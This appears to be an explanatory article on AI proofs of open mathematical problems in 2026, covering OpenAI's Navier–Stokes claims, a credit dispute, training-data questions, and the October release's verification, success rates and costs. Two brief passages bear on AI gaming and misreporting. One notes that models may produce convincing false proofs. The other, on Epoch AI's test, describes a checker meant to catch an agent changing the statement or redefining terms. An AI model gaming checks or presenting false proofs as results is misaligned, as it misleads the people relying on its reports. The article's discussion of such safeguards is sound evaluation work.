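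Bubeck disputes much of this. He says he contacted the pair to coordinate announcements and give them credit. His first message, quoted by TNW, offered them "all the academic accolades" for the result. He says the two sides discussed having Buckmaster lead a rewrite of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and that he, Bubeck, thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He says he never asked for Alpöge's name to be taken off Alpöge's own work. He apologized for the remark about Buckmaster's career, calling it an "extremely poor choice of words", and says he withdrew it immediately. Altman backed his account. No one has independently checked either version of these private conversations.

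There is less disagreement about who proved what. OpenAI credits Buckmaster and Alpöge with solving the forced Euler problem first, and credits its own model with solving Navier–Stokes and the unforced Euler problem. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

The similarity between the proofs is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that they "differ significantly", and Altman said that the approaches appeared to be different, which Buckmaster disputes. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said that the model had solved Euler by completely different means, but the article reported that the model's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. A similar method is not strong evidence of copying, because both teams could read Córdoba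 and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, and the official problem explicitly allows a smooth force in C and D, which OpenAI had assigned to some of its groups.

The rumor mattered because it prompted OpenAI to start. Even a vague and partly false report that an AI had solved Navier–Stokes was useful, because it suggested that an expensive attempt might succeed. Willison compared this to computer security, where a rumor of a flaw in a program can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. If the rumor also mentioned an outside force, it was far more useful. OpenAI has denied seeing any of the pair's work before its release, but that doesn't settle whether anyone had heard which method they were using. Bubeck was surprised to learn that the pair had solved Euler and not Navier–Stokes, which suggests that OpenAI's information was poor.

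### Could the Codex sessions have entered the training data?

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. On September 6, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had been able to access those sessions or had been trained on them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He wrote that he asked again about training and "did not get an answer."

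If an agent had looked up the drafts during the run, it would have been reading someone's unpublished work, and the lookup could appear in logs. OpenAI firmly denies that this happened. Noam Brown wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security machines with no live access to the web. The drafts could also have influenced the model less directly, through training. If they were in the training data, they could have changed the model's weights slightly weeks earlier, which might have made it more likely to try a certain idea even if no person or agent ever opened them.

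OpenAI first addressed the question of training in its September 8 announcement. It could not "rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. De-identifying data removes names and other details that show whose it is, but wouldn't necessarily remove a mathematical idea.

Whether OpenAI was allowed to train on the drafts depends on the type of account Buckmaster had. Popular AI and Axios both explained that OpenAI may use content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default. Live Science could not establish which type he had. The more basic problem, according to Willison, is that AI companies don't explain what using data to "improve" a model involves.

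OpenAI gave a second, much firmer answer on September 11, when a spokesperson told Australia's ABC that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" to have influenced the system, including through training. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user who quoted the statement, asked why it covered only two months, and how OpenAI could now rule out what it couldn't three days before.

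If OpenAI found that the model's training data contained no user sessions from after early July, that cutoff would explain why it could rule out later sessions but not earlier ones. This is a guess, since the quoted statement gave no reason. The statement also mentioned only Buckmaster's prompts, and Alpöge may have had sessions of his own.

If the second answer is accurate, it covers the most valuable material in Buckmaster's sessions, because the Euler breakthrough came on August 15, well within the two months. The dates alone make it fairly unlikely that the Euler proof reached the model, since OpenAI would have had to collect the drafts, process them and add them to the training data between August 15 and August 28. It was still possible, because training continued into September and the agents switched to a newer checkpoint during the run. Buckmaster publicly questioned OpenAI's sentence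 about the August 28 date on the day it appeared, according to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026).

The second answer does not settle the question for the earlier part of the project. Drafts from that period could have contained partial results and many failed attempts, and they would have shown that two capable mathematicians thought a smooth force was worth pursuing. That might have helped the model find the right approach. But the approach was already in published papers, and a few users' drafts would be a tiny part of the training data. On the available evidence, the model probably would have found the proof without the sessions. Buckmaster does not claim that it needed them, and says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data at all.

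Andreas Thom, a group theorist at TU Dresden, has asked too. He had spent months working on related problems in ChatGPT before OpenAI announced its non-sofic group in August. Notebookcheck reported that he asked two OpenAI researchers whether those conversations had entered the training data, and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. The reply was one line saying that it did not happen. Thom argues that this answered only the question about direct access.

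Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. TNW wrote that an investigation would need to find out which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on their data, and what the agents' logs contain. The logs would show whether the agents saw the drafts during the run, but only OpenAI's training records could establish if the model had learned from them beforehand.

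## What are the more than 100 solved problems, and which proofs have been checked?

OpenAI announced on September 21 that the August 28 model had resolved more than 100 problems, but it did not list them. The first public record of the work is the October 6 release, which contains 722 manuscripts in 372 result families. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which of these made up the September count, and nobody else seems to have worked it out.

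The dates on the manuscripts don't help much. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, dates the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science, to September 23. A dozen others that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) linked to in *The Mathocalypse* are dated from September 23 to October 5. Taken literally, these dates mean that none of these papers belongs to the September count.

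But a proof can exist well before the paper does. On September 11, Dor Minzer, a mathematician at MIT, began to hear that OpenAI might have proved the Unique Games Conjecture and would announce it soon. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported this in *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), roughly "Fearing that AI would overtake seven years of work, a mathematician and two Chinese doctoral students rush out a 95-page paper in three days". If the rumor was right, the model had this proof at least 12 days before the date on the manuscript, so the conjecture was probably among the "more than 100". There is no such hint for most of the other families.

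### What is in the release

OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved. About 100 more (27%) are solved in special cases, and about 37 show other progress, such as a better bound. Leech and colleagues also found that 78 of the results are counterexamples, which settle a question by giving a case where the expected statement fails. Most of the rest are general proofs.

Sources differ slightly on the number of results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gives 377 instead of 372. The family numbers in Fortnow's catalogue go up to at least 376, with gaps at 123 and 163, so some people may have gone by the numbering while others counted the families.

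The catalogue lists 40 families in theoretical computer science, 37 in combinatorics (the mathematics of finite arrangements), and some from other fields. A few of the problems are easy to explain. "Snaky in 21 Maker moves" is about a generalized form of tic-tac-toe in which one player tries to complete a snake of six squares. "The Euclidean plane cannot be colored with five colors" is about coloring every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a color. Mathematicians already knew that seven colors are enough and four are not, so ruling out five would narrow the minimum to six or seven.

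Leech and colleagues compared the release with a list of the top 500 open problems in mathematics and found apparent proofs of 90. AI models had ranked the problems, so the list is a rough guide to importance. The team judged at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

### The zeta function has no zeros above 7/8

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

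ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum is finite only when the real part of the complex number s is above 1, but mathematicians extend the function in a standard way to every other value except s = 1. A zero is a value of s where the function equals 0. Some zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. All the others lie in the critical strip, where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero in this strip has real part exactly 1/2 (John D. Cook, *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

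The zeros matter because they control how evenly the primes are spread. A good formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x, and each zero adds a wave to its error. A zero with real part 0.95 adds a wave whose height grows roughly like x^0.95. To limit the error, you have to show that no zero has too large a real part.

Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along the edge of the strip, which narrows with height. They had not proved that the real parts stay at or below any fixed number less than 1. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis says that such a number exists, and the August 28 model proved this for 7/8 in a 199-page paper. Because the zeros are symmetric about the center line, the proof also excludes real parts below 1/8. Together, the two excluded regions make up a quarter of the strip.

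There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the new theorem limits the error in estimating that number to about 10^21, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10^12. The theorem also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to estimate the number of primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. It therefore rules out Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of these functions very close to 1 that number theorists have long had to work around.

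This result has a Lean proof, so it counts as proved. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's standard library. According to Leech and colleagues, this leaves little room for a mistake in translating the result into Lean, and someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check.

Number theorists were more impressed by the theorem than by the novelty of the ideas. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that it was AI's most significant achievement in mathematics so far "by quite a margin". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker version. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Radziwiłł and Dunn pioneered some of the techniques used in the proof, so they have a stake in it but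 are also unusually good judges of it. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis.

Forty-five days later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released a four-page note and source code in Lean rather than a conventional paper, according to Maier (2026) in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The code is 17 million lines long, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thought was probably more than all the Lean humans have ever written. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians reported that they had run the code through several proof checkers. "We have full confidence that Alpöge's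 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct," they wrote, as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim for the Dirichlet L-functions, so it proves everything in the October theorem and much more. Clearing part of the strip is still useful for a larger class of functions, for which the full statement was still open on December 1. *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) describes work on widening the zero-free region for these functions.

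### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 mathematicians learned that no such procedure exists. The same question for fractions stayed open. An equation can have a solution in fractions but not in whole numbers, as 2x = 1 does.

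A computer can try every possible fraction in turn, and it will eventually find a solution if the equation has one. Otherwise the search goes on forever, and you can never tell whether to keep waiting. The problem is to find a method that always stops with the right answer, or to prove that there isn't one.

The model's 62-page manuscript contains an argument that no such method exists for fractions. The obvious proof would build on the 1970 result that none exists for whole numbers. That proof would need an equation in x and some extra unknowns that has a solution in fractions exactly when x is a whole number. You could then attach a copy of the equation to each unknown of any whole-number problem, and a method for fractions would solve that problem too, which is impossible. Nobody has found such an equation, and the manuscript's argument doesn't need one.

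This result is much less secure than the one about the zeta function. The argument depends on two other new manuscripts from the same release, one about elliptic curves and one about the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture in number theory. If either manuscript contains a serious error, the 62-page proof about Hilbert's problem fails too, even if it is otherwise correct. On October 10, Leech and colleagues described both manuscripts as unconfirmed. A complete Lean certificate for the theorem would have to include proofs of both, so it probably didn't have one then. One of the two manuscripts is dated October 7, a day after the release, so OpenAI apparently revised or replaced it.

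### The Unique Games Conjecture

Many practical problems involve finding the best of a huge number of possible arrangements, such as the best way to divide a network into two groups. Computer scientists believe that finding the exact optimum is hopeless for large cases, so they look for algorithms that get close. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about how close such algorithms can get.

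A unique game consists of unknowns, each of which takes one of k labels, and rules that each connect two unknowns. Once you choose a label for one of the two, exactly one label for the other satisfies the rule. If some choice of labels satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because the label of one unknown determines the labels of everything connected to it, so you need at most k guesses.

This method stops working as soon as a few rules have to be broken, because you don't know which ones to ignore. Khot conjectured that, with enough labels, no efficient algorithm can tell a game in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from one in which only 1% can, unless every problem in the class NP has an efficient algorithm, which few experts believe.

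The model's proof gives a procedure that turns any formula of 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a unique game. Nearly all the rules of the game can hold at once if the formula has a solution, and almost none can if it doesn't. An efficient algorithm for telling the two kinds of game apart would therefore solve 3-SAT. The proof works for any gap, not only 99% and 1%.

One consequence concerns Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more. A separate manuscript in the same family reaches this conclusion without using the conjecture.

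The family has a Lean certificate. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that "we're pretty sure that it's a proof" and gave the certificate as the reason.

When Minzer heard the rumor, he had worked on related questions for seven years. A few months earlier, he and two doctoral students had proved a relative of the conjecture, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, and they were still writing the paper. In these games, a label on one side of a rule can match up to four labels on the other. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how the three rushed to publish, and they posted 95 pages on September 14 with a note that the mathematics was complete but the presentation was not. According to Huxiu, the October 6 release, about three weeks later, included a stronger result, on 2-to-1 games. The human proof is still correct and still the first of its kind.

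### The Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions

In the plane, you can turn a needle to point in every direction within as small an area as you like. A shape can even contain a needle in every direction and have an area of zero. The Kakeya conjecture is that such a shape must still be large in another sense. As you cover it with smaller and smaller boxes, the number you need grows almost as fast as it would for a solid object. Mathematicians proved this for the plane long ago, but for three dimensions only in 2025.

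The October 6 release included a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions, which Slashdot listed among the main results. On October 26, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. That conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The new proof has a Lean version, so the four-dimensional theorem is true even if someone finds a mistake in the October 6 manuscript.

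One of the results on algorithms was also followed by a stronger one. The October 6 release contained a method for computing the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps. Seven weeks later OpenAI published a Lean-checked proof that the fewest steps possible, in the standard model of such computations, is about *n* times the square root of log *n*. Maier reported this in December in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. The later theorem is a good check on the earlier one because it is stronger and doesn't depend on the earlier proof.

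### Certificates, withdrawals and repairs

In the first days after the release, 42% of the 372 results (about 156) had a complete Lean certificate, according to Leech and colleagues. The other results, about 216, depended on a manuscript alone. According to the repository's introduction, "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

About 234 families count as full solutions and about 156 had Lean certificates, so between 18 and 156 were both fully solved and proved in Lean. If certificates were equally common among full and partial solutions, the number would be about 98. Counting only those, the October release would have contained roughly as many solved problems as OpenAI had announced in September, not several times as many.

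Even for the 156, nobody had confirmed by October 10 that the formal statements matched the original problems. This takes far less work than checking a proof (the statement for the zeta function is nine lines long), but it needs someone who knows the problem well. A badge in the catalogue also applies to a whole family, which may contain several papers, and a certificate for the main theorem may not cover the others.

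On October 7, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (a plus where there should have been a minus, or the reverse) and repaired 14 others. These 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts. Leech and colleagues correctly pointed out that repairs are normal in research mathematics, and 2.4% would be very low for a final count. But the real number of errors is almost certainly higher, because people found these almost immediately, when hardly anyone had read the work. Huxiu gave the same figures on October 23 and wrote that mathematicians had not yet fully confirmed the results.

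Some manuscripts, such as the one on Hilbert's problem, rely on other manuscripts, so a single mistake can invalidate several results. The theorem about the zeta function, which four other papers in the release cite, is less of a concern because it has been checked in Lean.

OpenAI said that it would add more Lean proofs to the repository as it obtained them. Producing them has become much easier. On November 11, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, described how AI's ability to translate proofs into Lean was changing the field. GPT-6 Astra needed only 17 hours for the Navier–Stokes proof in September. So if an important result from October still has no certificate after several months, that will be a reason to doubt it, but only a mild one, since some proofs rely on large areas of mathematics that nobody has yet put into Lean.

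### Strange proofs and familiar ideas

Lean can confirm a proof that no human understands, and in October nearly all of the proofs were of this kind. The best early account of trying to read one comes from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and has worked toward the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as he has known her. Aaronson published the text messages she sent him on the evening of the release.

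She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited earlier work without explaining why that work could be used where known results seemed to rule it out, and many of the citations were irrelevant. She asked Astra exactly what one central component of the proof was supposed to do, and it had to piece the answer together from claims scattered across the paper. OpenAI had already committed to improving the citations and exposition in future releases when it announced this one.

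Although she complained about the writing, she found the mathematics inventive, if strange. Proofs of this kind need a code, a way of writing labels as long strings so that a quick test can detect cheating. Researchers had a few standard codes, but the model's proof uses a new one with a peculiar recursive construction, which she called "alien craziness". She still suspects that a more natural proof exists, based on an existing code.

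Scientific American, as quoted by Slashdot, expected mathematicians to need months to work out which proofs contain new ideas and which mostly mix existing techniques. The few that experts have discussed so far seem to include both kinds. Dunn said that in its work on the zeta function, the model combined known ideas in a way that no one had thought of. Aaronson noted that the model's algorithm for multiplying matrices, which takes about *n*^2.25 steps, uses a completely different approach from the long series of human improvements before it.

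Surprise is another sign of how much a result adds. Aaronson wrote that a whole community had been trying to prove one of the results, that randomness gives no extra power to programs with very little memory, but that nobody had seriously doubted it. Another result concerns a question he and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007, whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any quantum operation if it had access to the right source of yes-or-no answers. Most experts guessed that it couldn't, but the model's manuscript argues that it can.

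Aaronson called October 6 "one of the biggest days in mathematical history", but he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. He didn't expect anyone to deploy the new Fourier transform method soon, because its advantage is tiny. Leech and colleagues said much the same about the zeta theorem. It removes the need for random choices from some algorithms, including a well-known test for primes, but the random versions are already fast. Aaronson thinks uses will come once people understand the new ideas well enough to apply them elsewhere.

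The time it takes to understand a proof seems to vary a lot. By October 19, less than two weeks after the release, number theorists had worked through the proof about the zeta function, helped by two of them having developed some of its methods. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is harder to understand. On December 2, Olga Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, offered a short derivation that builds on other people's simplification and exposition of Alpöge's Lean proof, but it leaves one essential estimate unproved. Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), wrote in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that he keeps telling his students that understanding is the goal, and that mathematics is not a race to prove something first "by button pressing".

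## How often did the model succeed, and at what cost?

When OpenAI published Astra's ten results in August, it did not disclose how many problems Astra had tried and failed to solve, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out. OpenAI did disclose that the August 28 model attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The October release contains 372 result families, so if every family counts as a success, the model succeeded on about 9.3% of the problems.

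### What counts as a success

The rate falls by more than half under the strictest definition.

| Definition of success | Number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published result family | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution or solution in special cases | about 335 | 8.4% |
| Full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean certificate by October 10 | about 156 | 3.9% |

Most people would take "solving an open problem" to mean a full solution, so 5.9% is the best single figure. The Lean figure is a minimum, because a proof without a certificate may still be correct.

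These rates are approximate. The 4,000 is a round number, and one family may answer several of the problems. The true rate would be higher if OpenAI held back results that it was still checking or thought too minor to publish, and lower if the manuscripts without certificates contain mistakes.

The figures also don't show how often the model wrote a convincing false proof, rather than reporting failure, on the other 3,600 or so problems. Such proofs waste mathematicians' time as well as computing power. If the model wrote one for a tenth of those problems, it would have produced about 360, nearly as many as the results OpenAI published.

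OpenAI had released the number of attempted problems, so the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) put it too strongly when he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, the day after the release, that "we know nothing about the failure rate". He complained more fairly that OpenAI had not described the "same procedure" it referred to well enough for him to tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go or revised it repeatedly with feedback from Lean.

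### The earlier figure of 45%

Leech and colleagues called 372 results from 4,000 problems "insanely impressive", but pointed out that OpenAI's earlier announcement had a much higher rate, 45%. They linked to an X post by Elliot Glazer, the mathematician who had doubted that Astra was a step change. The figure probably comes from OpenAI's September 8 chart, which compared the highest success rates of Astra and the August 28 model on a selected set of open problems. Leech and colleagues left out the problem set and Astra's score, without which it is hard to know how impressive 45% is.

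The success rate fell from 45% to 9.3% most likely because the 4,000 problems were harder on average than the selected ones. It doesn't mean the model got worse, since OpenAI said in September that training was continuing and performance was still improving. If 500 of the 4,000 were about as approachable as those in the chart, and the model solved 45% of these, or 225, it would need only 147 successes among the other 3,500, a rate of 4.2%, to reach the total of 372.

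Computing power may also explain some of the difference. If the 45% was the highest point on a chart of success against inference compute, the model probably had a lot of compute for each problem. The October results took much less compute than the Navier–Stokes proof, and OpenAI may have had the model try most of the 4,000 problems only briefly.

### Why more tries mean more solutions

A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem can go very differently. Let *p* be the chance that a single try succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if the tries are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

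1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance of success per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

With 100 tries at each of 4,000 problems, a model with a 0.1% chance of success per try would solve about 380 problems, while a more skilled model with a 1% chance would solve about 2,540.

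But the table also shows that more tries can make up for less skill. A total near 372 could come from a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each try that tries every problem 100 times, or from one with a 1% chance that tries each ten times. A model that tries each problem only once would need a chance of nearly 10%. We can't tell from the number of solved problems which of these very different models is closest to the truth, and OpenAI's figure of 4,000 doesn't settle it because it counts problems, not tries.

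The choice of problems affects the success rate just as much. *FrontierMath Erdős* describes two other tests with very different results. In the second round of First Proof, mathematicians set ten problems that they had already solved with short, unpublished proofs. Four AI systems attempted them, and for seven of the ten, at least one attempt received a passing grade. In the other test, a proof-searching agent attempted 353 statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, or 2.5%. The tests used different systems, so difficulty doesn't explain the whole gap, but a problem that somebody has already solved with a short proof is more likely to be solved than one that may have no proof within reach.

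After Astra constructed a non-sofic group, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable both proved in their ordinary chat interfaces that such groups exist, according to a reaction collected by thezvi. That case doesn't show how often either model solves open problems, because people chose the problem after seeing Astra solve it.

The only figure for the number of attempts behind Astra's August results is a rumor. theHigherGeometer quoted "inside sources" from a mathematician's blog, who had heard that OpenAI tried "something like 500 problems" to get its ten solutions, which would be a success rate of 2%. All ten had Lean certificates, so the fairest comparison is with the August 28 model's 3.9%, which is about twice as high. But even if the rumor is right, the comparison is weak, because Astra may have solved more than the ten published problems, and the two models probably had different problems and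 budgets.

### About three hours per result

OpenAI said the average October result cost about as much as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium plan for individual users. Leech and colleagues estimated this "very very roughly" at $100 to $1,000, assuming 1 to 20 million tokens.

The three-hour average could include results that took much longer. OpenAI said that the theorem about the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues took this to mean that it needed far more than three hours. That is a reasonable guess, although a different procedure could also have involved more human guidance. If this result took 300 hours and OpenAI included it in the average, it would account for about 50 minutes of the three hours, and the other results would average about two hours and 10 minutes.

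The average rules out another effort on the scale of the Navier–Stokes run, which used about 880,000 agent-hours. A run that size would add more than 2,000 hours to the average across 372 results.

OpenAI's estimate covers results, so it leaves out the problems the model failed to solve. If the model tried each of the 4,000 problems once for three hours, it would use 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours per result family and 51 per full solution. At the prices Leech and colleagues estimated, this would cost between $400,000 and $4 million.

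| | Successful tries only | One three-hour try at all 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per result family | $100–$1,000 | $1,100–$11,000 |
| Cost per full solution | not disclosed separately | $1,700–$17,000 |

The second column may still be too low, because a successful attempt can stop as soon as it has a proof, while a failed one often continues until it runs out of time or money. Trying each problem more than once would also raise the cost. On the same assumptions, a hundred tries per problem would cost between $40 million and $400 million, much more than the Navier–Stokes run, so OpenAI probably tried most problems far fewer times.

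Even $17,000 is cheap for solving a serious open problem, which can take a mathematician years. That figure excludes the cost of training the model and the salaries of the people who chose the problems and prepared the release.

### One agent and one prompt

Almost all of the October results came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to OpenAI. Scientific American, as quoted by Slashdot, wrote that this "would be a striking difference" from the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes. A proof that one agent finds from one prompt is much better evidence about the model's ability, which is hard to separate from the surrounding system in the Navier–Stokes run.

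The claim describes how a successful attempt worked. It would still be true if OpenAI had given the same prompt to 100 agents and 99 of them had failed, since the proof would have come from one agent and one prompt. It also leaves out the work of choosing 4,000 suitable problems and writing them as prompts.

Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, objected that outsiders cannot repeat the single-agent results without access to the model. That leaves OpenAI as the only source for the claims about how little help and computing the model needed. Anyone can check a proof without knowing where it came from, so the objection doesn't affect whether the theorems are true.

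OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered Sutherland directly. In the October 6 announcement, it wrote that it was "working to responsibly release the model that produced these results". Releasing it would meet part of the objection, but outsiders would also need the prompts. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI had published these for only ten of the proofs, along with condensed summaries of the model's attempts.

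Even with access to the model and a prompt, one failed attempt to repeat a result would be weak evidence against it. If each try has a 10% chance of success, a single try will fail nine times out of ten even when the original result was genuine. A success could also mislead, because the proofs are now public and the model might have seen them in training or found them on the web. A good test would run an offline copy of the original checkpoint many times on each prompt. This would measure *p* directly for those ten problems, but not for the other 3,990.

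### A test with every failure counted

In a 2026 lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao warned that most evidence about AI's mathematical ability had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". He gave four reasons for caution, and Adamczewski and Bloom added a fifth, the lack of comparisons between models. They designed a test for Epoch AI to deal with these problems. The table compares that test with OpenAI's October release.

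| Weakness of the evidence | OpenAI's October release | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Companies announce successes but not failures | About 4,000 problems attempted | Results for all 68 conjectures |
| The cost is unclear | Average computing per result, without failures | At most $300 and 72 hours per attempt |
| People may have guided the model | One prompt in almost all cases, ten prompts published | No human help during an attempt |
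| The answer may already be in the literature | Open problems | Open problems |
| Nobody compares models on the same problems | No comparison in the announcement | Five models on the same conjectures |

Choosing open problems prevents a model from copying a complete solution, but the main ideas may still be in older papers.

Bloom selected the conjectures from the 652 problems in his Erdős database that were still open in August 2026. He has criticized using the full database to measure AI progress, because many of its problems are obscure and some need only a small change to a known technique. For this test he chose problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human found them.

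Each conjecture has a fixed statement in Lean, and the model must prove either the statement or its negation. The agent can use a computer algebra system and search an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, but has no internet access. A separate checker makes sure that the agent hasn't changed the statement, redefined a term or left a gap in the proof. This makes false successes very unlikely, but a model can still fail if it finds a correct argument but can't translate it into Lean. The scores may therefore substantially understate the models' mathematical ability.

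A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%). Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none. Each of the 68 attempts cost up to $300, so each solution cost at most about $10,000. Two successes are too few for a precise estimate of the success rate. If the 68 conjectures are treated as a random sample of similar problems, the result is compatible with a true rate between about 0.4% and 10%.

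Astra's failed attempts also went over budget. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. At Astra's actual prices, the failed attempts cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost less than $300 at those prices. But Astra had been told that it had more money left than it did, and might have paced its work differently with the correct figure.

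The correction removed a third solution, which had cost $405, to the first problem in Bloom's database. Erdős posed the problem in 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The first *n* powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, and the largest of them is 2^(*n*−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra proved that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction.

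### What repeated attempts found

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra more tries at the same conjectures, with larger budgets and some changes to the agent. These runs don't count toward the 3% score, but they help check the formula for repeated tries.

| Erdős problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
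| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 56 conjectures each had between two and five completed attempts, 172 in total, and Astra solved none of them.

The formula works for a single problem with a fixed chance of success, but not for a whole list with one average chance. If Astra had a 3% chance on every problem, the probability of it solving a given problem on all six of six tries would be less than one in a billion. It clearly had a very high chance on problem 74 and a chance near zero on many others. Extra tries add little in either case. They help most with problems like 548 and 571, where Astra succeeded once in three tries. If the true chance is one in three, Astra would find a proof within three tries about 70% of the time.

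This also explains why spending more brought diminishing returns. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, about 11 times as much as a single run at the planned limit, but raised the number of solved conjectures only from two to five. Each solved conjecture therefore cost $44,000, more than four times as much as in the main test. If OpenAI's 4,000 problems are similarly uneven, running the August 28 model ten times as long on them would give far fewer than ten times as many results.

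The published results do not include the August 28 model, and its 5.9% can't fairly be compared with Astra's 3%. Bloom chose his problems for their difficulty, and Epoch AI required a complete Lean proof within a fixed budget. OpenAI chose its own problems and counted solutions that existed only as manuscripts. However, the October manuscript on coloring the plane argues that five colors are not enough, which contradicts one of Bloom's 68 conjectures, that the minimum is exactly five. If the proof is correct, it disproves a conjecture that Astra failed to settle, though the model may have spent more than Epoch AI's $300 limit.

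## What does the pace show about reinforcement learning for reasoning?

OpenAI has not attributed the August 28 model's gains to reinforcement learning (RL). Its Navier–Stokes announcement covers training, agents, tools and tokens, but not RL. TechSpot made the connection, treating the proof as part of a growing effort to train models on tasks with a clear pass or fail. This is a reasonable guess, but whether it is right depends on what kind of training OpenAI started on August 28.

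### What began on August 28?

"Training" could mean pretraining from scratch, applying RL to an existing model, or both. Whichever it was, OpenAI was acting on a "step change" in performance by September 1, four days after training began.

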